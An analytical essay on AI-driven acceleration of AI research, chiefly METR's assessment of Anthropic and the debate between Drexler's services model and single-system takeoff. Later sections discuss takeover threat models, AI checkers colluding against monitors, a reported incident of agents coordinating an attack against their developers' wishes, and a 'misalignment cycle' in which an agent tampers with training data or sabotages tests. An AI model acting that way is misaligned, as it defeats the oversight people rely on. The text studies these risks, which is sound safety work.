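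In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less definite, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

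METR published a fuller answer alongside this review on 5 November. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewing the company's researchers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

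The main public evidence is that Anthropic's models have been improving faster on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that since October 2025 scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
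|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's benchmark figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold.

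Whether progress has reached the twofold threshold depends partly on what the threshold counts. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. But the comparison period runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using Claude to write code, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. The evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1.8 from 2.1, and the low end of METR's range, 1.3, is well below the threshold.

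### What else could have caused it?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, which had been the obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. When Mythos Preview's scores jumped in the spring, the newsletter post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cited leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If size explained the jump, progress would slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, took a similar view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought that Mythos was a single data point and that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic has since trained at least three stronger models, and they have stayed on the steeper trend line.

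Other causes are harder to rule out. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted so long. That reasoning is sound for a single event, but a laboratory might have two lucky years in a row. Infobae also reports that METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

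Readers can't examine the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

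### The public trend

Epoch AI's public data also show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

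People developed that method, and it raised the scores of every laboratory that adopted it. A steeper line can therefore come from one good idea, without feedback from AI to AI research. If that feedback had become strong, the line should have kept getting steeper. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same. He was always sceptical of this argument and thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models refute it.

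The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the size of that jump. He used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's internal score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude made mistakes, because one older model's score didn't match. But the post notes that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its internal scores.

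A steady public trend and a faster one inside Anthropic could both be real. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by hugobowne, Anthropic built its index with Epoch's method but added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, with so few links to the public data that the two indexes' scores aren't directly comparable. The public trend also follows the best scores from any company. If Anthropic sped up while it was catching up with OpenAI, its own scores would rise faster while the best public scores kept rising at the old pace.

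METR's finding deserves more weight than the public trend because METR saw newer models and spoke to the people who built them. But the finding covers only one company, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### Directing agents or developing a successor

Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This suggests that the acceleration so far comes from people directing many agents. The 26 per cent that Claude "leads" and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days are consistent with this.

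Employees' estimates of their own productivity have risen much faster than progress has. In informal Slack polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company in proportion.

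Amdahl's law shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could shrink to a twofold gain for the company. If AI speeds up twelvefold the tasks that used to take about 55 per cent of the time, and the rest of the work is unchanged, overall speed doubles. Making those tasks instantaneous would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2 times. Any large further gain would have to come from the other 45 per cent, which presumably includes reviewing results, waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. These numbers are only illustrative, because the poll is unreliable and the twelvefold and twofold gains are measured from different starting points.

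A doubled pace could therefore be either a one-off gain that soon levels off or the early part of a self-sustaining acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration, at 9 per cent per index point when 15 would be needed, but they relied on the same sort of self-reports. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the conclusion.

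The results don't completely fit either picture. The single-system picture requires a model that designs its successor alone, and no model does that yet. Hanson expected the gains to spread freely through a community, but that doesn't seem to be happening either. Anthropic's researchers work with models that outsiders can't use, and the company withheld METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors. In this respect it resembles UberTool, the imaginary firm that keeps its best tools for its own toolmakers. Whether thousands of copies of one company's model count as a single system is a separate question.

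Better data could show which way the laboratories are moving. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last figure would reveal the most about how AI contributes to progress. Even if Claude wrote every line of code at Anthropic, it would still be an excellent tool for the company's researchers as long as people supplied every new training method. If Claude began to supply most of the methods used to develop the next Claude, people would be supervising a model that develops its successor.

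## Are the many tools merging into one model or one laboratory?

The agents that help Anthropic's staff with research run on versions of one family of models, Claude. In 2019 Drexler expected many separate services to do this kind of work. He could turn out to be wrong if one general model takes over the work of many tools, or if one laboratory gets so far ahead that other people's tools hardly matter.

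### One model in place of many services

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI published GPT-2. More than four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the report had missed some crucial details. The post took the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That makes sense when training is cheap. But when a good model takes a vast amount of computing power, it is much cheaper to train one foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to each task with a little extra training, called fine-tuning.

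The post illustrates this with invented prices. Suppose automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and take a long time to reach the rest. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Much of the automation would arrive in one "lump", the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

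The author said this updated Drexler's model rather than contradicting it. Generality had grown gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a single general model might take a while to arrive. Specialised models would also remain in use because they are cheaper to run, and a company translating documents doesn't need a model that could do a chief executive's job.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought the post gave Drexler too much credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. He replied that there were millions of AIs only in the trivial sense that GPT-4 had many copies, which Yudkowsky had also expected. The copies had the same values and memories, and any upgrade applied to all of them. He wrote that AI could have developed into a market of modular services, but the result was three big laboratories with three big models.

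The author answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service, as Drexler had described, whose values shifted with the prompt, and that it did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals. Kokotajlo attributed this to business strategy and said that companies were moving towards agents. He was right about the move to agents, and the author's description of GPT-4 no longer fits systems that work for hours on their own.

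Drexler conceded in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many. He also accepted that language models weakened his argument about the complexity of a single agent "significantly (but not decisively)". But he maintained that a general model can fill a focused role. A developer can tell one copy to write code and another to look for bugs, and give each a limited task, a time limit and access to only the files it needs. The same model can then be a component of many services.

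In his later essay for AI Prospects, Drexler mentions people who expect the ecosystem to collapse into a single opaque agent. He writes that people are now making a strenuous and "probably adequate" effort to oppose this. That is a much weaker defence than arguing that such an agent would be harder to build, because it depends on what people choose to do.

The use of general models therefore contradicts the expectation, fairly or unfairly attributed to Drexler, that developers would train a separate system for each task. But it is consistent with his main claim, that AI research can be automated without any system rewriting itself, because a laboratory can use one general model for every step of research and still get its next model through ordinary training.

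### Why tools become agents

Drexler's answer assumes that people will keep general models in bounded roles. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they won't, because agents perform better. He uses "tool" to mean an AI that only provides information for a person to act on, such as a map program that suggests a route, and "agent" to mean one that takes the action itself.

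Part of his argument is economic. If a person causes half of the delay in an automated trading system, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from improving the rest of the system to twofold, and a competitor who removes the person escapes that limit. People may also stop being useful as checkers. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made an error, such as clicking on the wrong square.

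Gwern also thinks that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a question and which experiment to run next, so it should become better than a tool even at answering questions. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also shows only that a good enough agent exists, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get better results from a tool.

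Language models support the argument about learning only in part. They acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, and Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". The economic argument has held up better. Companies turned models that predicted text into agents, and those agents do a growing share of the research in AI laboratories. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that laboratories build agents because their users want them. It also claims that AIs tend to become more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this.

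But Gwern's argument doesn't imply any particular number of agents, since a laboratory could replace a thousand tools with one agent or a thousand.

### One agent or a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with matched limits on the total number of steps. The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35 per cent on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63 per cent. The team did well because one agent could follow the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations.

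In a planning game, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

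Some of the gains that other studies report come from extra attempts rather than teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies. In one of them, a single run answered 67.0 per cent of questions correctly, and five agents that debated reached 71.5 per cent. However, a majority vote among the five agents before any debate reached 74.7 per cent, so debate looked helpful only in comparison with the single run. Against fairer baselines of this kind, teams in the nine studies were about four percentage points worse on average.

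Talking is also expensive, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. For *K* agents and *T* rounds of discussion, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the number of separate attempts that the same amount of text would pay for:

equivalent attempts = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the share of an attempt's text that the model writes rather than reads. If *r* is one half, a two-round debate among five agents uses as much text as 20 separate attempts, and one among ten agents uses as much as 65.

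Agents can also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round 20 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer correct it, while 10 per cent of those with a right answer abandon it. A team that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains five percentage points in the first round, but one that starts at 80 per cent loses four. The break-even point is an accuracy of two-thirds. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks.

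Other results suggest that one agent can often take over a team's roles. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model that played each role in turn matched or slightly beat a team of its own copies, at much lower cost. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a single agent with a library of written skills can also come close to a team, but that it chooses skills badly once the library gets too large, especially if the skills are too alike. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams when both were given the same amount of reasoning, but its theory predicts that teams become competitive once a single agent can no longer make good use of its whole context, as can happen on long tasks.

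These studies compare agents with other agents, so they don't test Gwern's claim that agents beat tools, but they do suggest which parts of AI research might merge. A hundred agents can easily divide up a hundred independent experiments, but interpreting the results together is harder to divide because each agent would need to know most of what the others know. This supports Ngo's objection to Drexler more for planning research than for carrying it out.

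The evidence is still a poor guide to what laboratories do now. Kim and colleagues used teams of up to four agents and models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Commercial systems are much larger. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 can split a task among up to 300 sub-agents, although Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation of diminishing returns beyond a handful.

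### Are 30,000 copies one system?

Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at the same time. They resemble a single system in some respects and a large workforce in others.

| | What the agents have in common | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies of the same version are identical | The company may run several versions |
| Memory | Everything the model learned in training | The files, messages and results each has seen |
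| Instructions | General rules for every copy | Role, tools, permissions and task |
| Goals | Tendencies acquired in training | The result each agent has to produce |

The shared weights matter mainly because an improvement to the model reaches every agent at once. If all 30,000 agents ran on one model and a new version made each 1 per cent more productive, the company would gain the equivalent of 300 extra agents on the day it switched.

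Kokotajlo's point about shared memories applies only to what the model learned in training. When an agent discovers that a method fails, it has to write this down for the others to read, or the company has to train it into the next version. If 30,000 agents each read one message from every other agent, they would read about 900 million messages per round. Large groups therefore need coordinators, summaries and shared files, and some detail gets lost. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' views of the situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions.

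Even identical copies of a model can end up with different jobs. *Avalon-M1* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of agents had only messaging tools. On a task to translate mathematics into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, about a dozen helpers became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. On a task about a knowledge base, a team running on the same model formed no such layer.

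Goals are the hardest to compare. Copies of a model probably share whatever tendencies it acquired in training, including any its developers didn't notice. But two copies will argue opposite sides of a question if someone tells them to, so shared tendencies don't necessarily produce a shared plan. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tests whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team whose members all run on that model but have different roles and tools.

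Whether the copies count as one system therefore depends on why we are asking. They are close to one system when an improvement to the weights reaches all of them at once, but they are many when each has to find out what another has learned. Yudkowsky's argument needs them to share a purpose, which at the moment comes mostly from the company that assigns the tasks.

### What would let one laboratory pull ahead?

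Several items on Hanson's 2008 list of what widens or narrows a leader's advantage apply directly to AI laboratories.

| Factor | Effect on the gap | AI laboratories now |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens it | A few companies have far more chips than the rest |
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Widens it | Good models earn money for chips and help build their successors |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it | People disagree about how much of the progress comes from big ideas |
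| Competitors can learn what others are doing | Narrows it | Researchers publish some methods and change jobs, but companies keep many methods secret |
| Competitors share standards | Narrows it | Nearly all frontier models are transformers |

Hanson thought leaks and shared standards would usually spread the gains among projects. Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay within one project, partly because he thought only a few deep insights, perhaps ten, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. He roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as clever as a person's, which would let a small project get very far without buying many machines.

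He doubted that even AIs with the same design could trade improvements. Two of them might each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". Each AI's improvements would therefore stay with it and compound.

### Who was right in 2008?

People who have revisited the debate disagree about who won. One reviewer, who checked its predictions about 15 years later, thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. The reviewer sided with him on sharing between AI systems because laboratories had settled on neural networks, mostly transformers, so an improvement to the transformer could help with speech, images and text. Researchers could also adapt one trained network to many uses, and sometimes merge two by averaging their weights.

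Others thought Yudkowsky was right on this point, arguing that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse very little of what earlier ones learned. Averaging two networks works only if they began training together, which is rarely true of models from different companies. One company's model can learn from another's by training on its answers, but this is slow. Both sides have a point, since methods have turned out to be easy to transfer, but learned knowledge is still hard to move between separately trained models.

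The reviewer also sided with Hanson on hardware, because nearly all the major advances since 2012 had relied on enormous increases in computing power. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. That may be true, but Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with ordinary computers has held up poorly, because nobody has trained a frontier model that way.

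Yudkowsky judged Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand, more accurately than Hanson did. He thought it nearly worthless, while Hanson thought it promising. Yudkowsky has also claimed that general models such as GPT-3 vindicated him, because Hanson had expected each domain to need separate work, but the reviewer couldn't find a clear prediction of such models in the debate. Kokotajlo nevertheless thought Yudkowsky had been right, and Hanson and Drexler wrong, about whether AI would look like a single agent.

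The reviewers also disagreed about the role of insights. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the improvements that led to GPT-4 to "hundreds of complicated things" whose effects multiplied, which sounds like Hanson's account of innovation. A sceptic replied that the main differences between GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and that someone would soon match GPT-4 with simple code.

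Hanson was right that AI designs would become more alike, making methods easy to copy. This removes Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting gains to stay in one place. But they can still stay there for other reasons. A company can keep a method secret even if every competitor could use it, and a competitor may lack the chips to benefit from a method it knows.

### The loop inside one laboratory

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, relies on these other reasons. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which keeps its best models for its own research. The first, Agent-1, makes the company's algorithms improve 50 per cent faster. Later, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, but bottlenecks limit overall progress to four times the normal pace. Then 300,000 copies of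 Agent-4 make a year's progress every week and work on designing Agent-4's successor.

In this scenario, OpenBrain has huge data centres, and human researchers direct the work at first. The laboratory improves itself by building a model, using many copies of it as researchers, and building the next model with their help, rather than through a single program that rewrites itself. The scenario therefore takes its mechanism largely from Drexler and its expectation that the gains will stay in one place from Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo had already written in the comments on the 2023 post that an AI takeoff as early as 2026 would happen at one of the big laboratories, and that a later one would leave more room for Drexler's picture.

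This version is more plausible than a lone program, because it starts from something laboratories already do. But it needs the feedback inside one company to be strong enough and rivals to fall behind. Even in the story, OpenBrain's lead isn't secure, since Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2. If gains flow between laboratories instead, Burtsev's result about networks applies, and the laboratories could accelerate together even though none could alone.

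### What leads and lags can show

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. No laboratory pulled away from its rivals in that period, at least in the models it released. In 2023, Anthropic expected that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", as quoted in a comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. The index showed little sign of this by June 2026, but the later cycles Anthropic meant have barely begun.

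Frequent changes in which laboratory leads don't prove that research gains are spreading. Suppose two laboratories improve at the same rate and share nothing. If each releases a model every four months, and their releases are two months apart, the lead will change every two months. Their rates could match because each made the same discoveries independently, or because one made up for worse methods with more chips.

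Open models are a better test, because anyone can download and modify them. The best ones are about four months behind the best closed models, so a capability doesn't stay exclusive for long, but we can't tell from this gap how it spread. The developers of an open model may have read a paper, hired someone who knew the method, worked it out themselves or trained on a closed model's answers. In the last case, they could copy much of what the closed model does without learning how it was built.

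The lag will be more informative if one laboratory keeps accelerating. Suppose the leader doubles its pace while the open developers keep their old one. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress and the lag has grown from four months to eight. If the lag instead stays at four months, either the leader's gains are reaching the open developers or they have found their own way to speed up.

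Computing power is more concentrated than knowledge. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, and that a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. A published method is therefore worth much more to a company that can test it at full scale. But several companies have enough chips to compete, so concentrated computing power doesn't imply a single winner. It also doesn't imply that these companies keep their methods secret. In the comments, an acquaintance of Drexler's recalled that Drexler could easily imagine his whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

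Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as those Anthropic's staff use, which matter most for the feedback within a laboratory. If a laboratory uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the laboratory has had seven months of research with a better assistant than the open developers had. This doesn't prove that the laboratory leads other large companies, which may have equally good unreleased models. A laboratory that waited longer to release its models could even fall behind on the public index while getting further ahead in private.

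## What does each picture imply about catastrophic risk?

How far one laboratory can pull ahead matters for safety, because the classic account of an AI catastrophe depends on a lead. Good attached a condition to his hopes for an ultraintelligent machine, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out what might happen if it were not:

1. An AI system becomes good at AI research and improves itself, or its successors, very quickly.
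2. It gets so far ahead that no other system, company or government can match it.
3. Its goals differ from what its developers intended.
4. Nobody can correct it, because it resists anything that would stop it from achieving those goals.

The last step doesn't assume malice, because a system with almost any large, open-ended goal has reason to keep running, gather resources and protect its goals from change, since each makes success more likely. Drexler accepts this reasoning for some systems but says it doesn't apply to one with a bounded task. For example, a translation program gains nothing from running after it finishes the document, even if it knows more history and chemistry than any human.

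Drexler also questions the second step. Bostrom used "superpowers" to mean abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, in which one AI exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler distinguishes these from abilities that are only enormous by today's standards. For example, an AI that could break into any of today's computers would have little power over a world where equally capable AI had already secured the computers.

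### Which steps need a single system?

| Step | Does it need a single system? | What changes if many systems drive progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid improvement | No | Many tools can also accelerate one another |
| Decisive lead | No, but the gains must stay in one place | Rivals of similar strength remain if the gains spread |
| Wrong goals | No | Systems may have different faults, or copies may share one |
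| No correction | Partly | Other systems can help if they are independent and quick enough |

The decisive lead is the step that depends most on which picture is right, though it requires only that the gains stay in one place, not that they occur in a single program. If a company or a state had such a lead, an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted might still be dangerous, because it could help them seize power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They add that automating government work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power.

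Having many developers makes an accident more likely but may make each accident less serious. If ten developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18 per cent. The others could use their own systems to contain it if defence can keep up with attack, but it won't always. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. A system could therefore cause a catastrophe without having a lead over any other system.

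### Drexler's safety case

Drexler thinks services are safer mainly because they separate development from use, while a self-improving agent combines them. Developers can build a component, test it in many settings and leave it unchanged while people use it. If a system keeps rewriting itself, its past test results may be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

Drexler also relies on each service having a bounded task. He argues that a more strongly optimised system will be easier to contain, though many people worry about the opposite. Optimising a system for a task removes wasted effort, so its components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is convincing for translation, but less so for an agent that spends days on an open research problem, where exploring widely is part of the task.

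Drexler would also have several AI systems propose answers while others compete to find faults in them. He distinguishes three roles for people in research. People participate when they have to approve every experiment, which slows the work down. They guide research when they set objectives and judge results, and they monitor it when they watch how the systems use information and computing power. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so he concludes that research can run at full speed without giving up human control.

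He leaves open what the monitors should look for and how they should intervene. He also assumes that basic research has no direct effect on the outside world. That assumption is weaker now that the agents doing research can run code and sometimes reach the internet. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists several real incidents this year in which companies partly lost control of agents. All began with agents the companies were using internally.

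Finally, Drexler expects superhuman services to come before superhuman agents, which would give people time to prepare. AI attackers and defenders could compete in simulations that favour the attackers, and governments could then install the defences that succeeded. He thinks people could then live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share their values. He offers this only as a sketch, and it requires powerful countries to accept a great deal of surveillance. It also requires a long gap between services and agents, but laboratories already turn their most general models into agents.

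### The risks he concedes

Drexler thinks AI services could still be dangerous. Criminals and hostile states could use them to do harm. Legitimate uses could also destroy businesses and jobs, invade privacy or upset the military balance. Some services would harm people who welcome them, as addictive games already do. He thinks AI could help detect and stop bad actors, but he sees disruption as partly a political problem, because the people who cause it and the people who suffer from it may both have legitimate interests.

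Two other risks are closer to the single-system threat model. Services that depend on one another might together behave like an agent that nobody designed, and advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Drexler sees a particularly hard problem in agents that people deliberately direct to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Is collusion easy to avoid?

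AI checkers are useful only if they don't collude with the systems they check. Drexler claims that developers can "readily" avoid this by using many systems that differ from one another. Suppose 20 critics examine a deceptive answer from an AI, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along with the deception. The chance that all 20 go along with it is about 1 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always decide alike.

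Large numbers therefore help only under certain conditions, which Drexler lists. Agents in today's laboratories often fail to meet them.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Agents in an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Many systems, any one of which can expose a deception | Many agents, but people see little of what they do |
| Different histories and conflicting objectives | Often copies of one model working towards one result |
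| Single decisions that other systems can't observe | Long tasks with shared files and messages |
| Little common knowledge of their situation | The same training and often the same instructions |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. This shows that similar agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes, but not that they would do so under Drexler's conditions.

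Blocking messages between systems may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites research showing that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market, without communicating. Drexler's conditions would rule this out, because they require each system to make a single decision that the others can't see, but sellers in a real market set prices repeatedly, and their competitors can see them.

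A more extreme objection is that superintelligent systems would infer that others like them exist and would cooperate without any contact. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to do this would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have reasons to expose a deception. This is a good reply if the developers have built a varied group of systems.

His claim is plausible for the case he had in mind, a panel of separate systems that answer questions about safety. He also thought engineers would want such a panel anyway because it would give better answers. But laboratories have found reasons to do the opposite, since agents get more done when they share notes, and a company has little commercial reason to use a rival's model, or a weaker one of its own, just for variety. Developers can avoid collusion, but they have to give up more to do so than his word "readily" suggests.

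### When the whole is more dangerous than its parts

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, draw on Drexler's model but are less confident that it is safe. They think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One plans the report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends.

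The same can happen with harmful abilities. One agent might find weaknesses in software, another write programs and a third rent servers. Each could pass its own safety test even though together they can carry out an attack. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. The group could also become general without anyone noticing. Its abilities might grow slowly, or jump when somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks.

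When something goes wrong, it may also be hard to find anyone responsible. Suppose a company's agent hires a second company's agent, which relies on a third company's data, and a customer loses a lot of money. Each company may be able to show that its part worked as intended. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They propose giving every agent an identity tied to a legal owner, keeping a tamper-proof record that traces each decision, and requiring agents to put down a deposit before high-stakes tasks, which they lose if they cause harm through malice or negligence.

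These rules are part of a larger plan with four layers of protection: the design of the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would have circuit breakers, as stock exchanges do, to slow or halt activity if agents create new tools or trade unusually fast. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single general AI, because regulators can see transactions between agents but can't read a neural network's reasoning.

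That advantage is real where different companies' agents trade openly, but it is smaller inside a laboratory, where thousands of copies share weights and files. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that layers of protection work well when they fail for different reasons, but copies of one model might get past several layers through the same weakness. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could drive careful ones out of the market unless customers pay extra for certified safety.

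The plan also needs somebody to run the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people build deliberately from those that arise unplanned as people adopt agents. If an unplanned economy has no boundary around it, it amounts to agents taking part in the human economy. Research that spreads through published papers, open models and open code looks much more like this than like a market where someone controls who can take part.

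### Errors that pass from one model to the next

An AI that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong goals tampers with the training data or the reward signal so that its more capable successor inherits those goals. The agent might also sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. A model could also pass on a fault without anyone intending it. For example, a model that favours convincing answers over correct ones might reward its successor for the same habit.

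Anthropic also worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Whether it does depends on how many faults survive testing and correction. If each fault in one generation leads to an average of 1.2 in the next, there will be about six times as many after ten generations. If the average is 0.8, only about a tenth will remain. Handing research to AI could make models safer if AI becomes able to find and fix faults faster than it introduces them. Anthropic thinks models might solve alignment problems that people haven't.

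Nobody can measure this number well at the moment, because tests can miss faults. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, from models in normal use.

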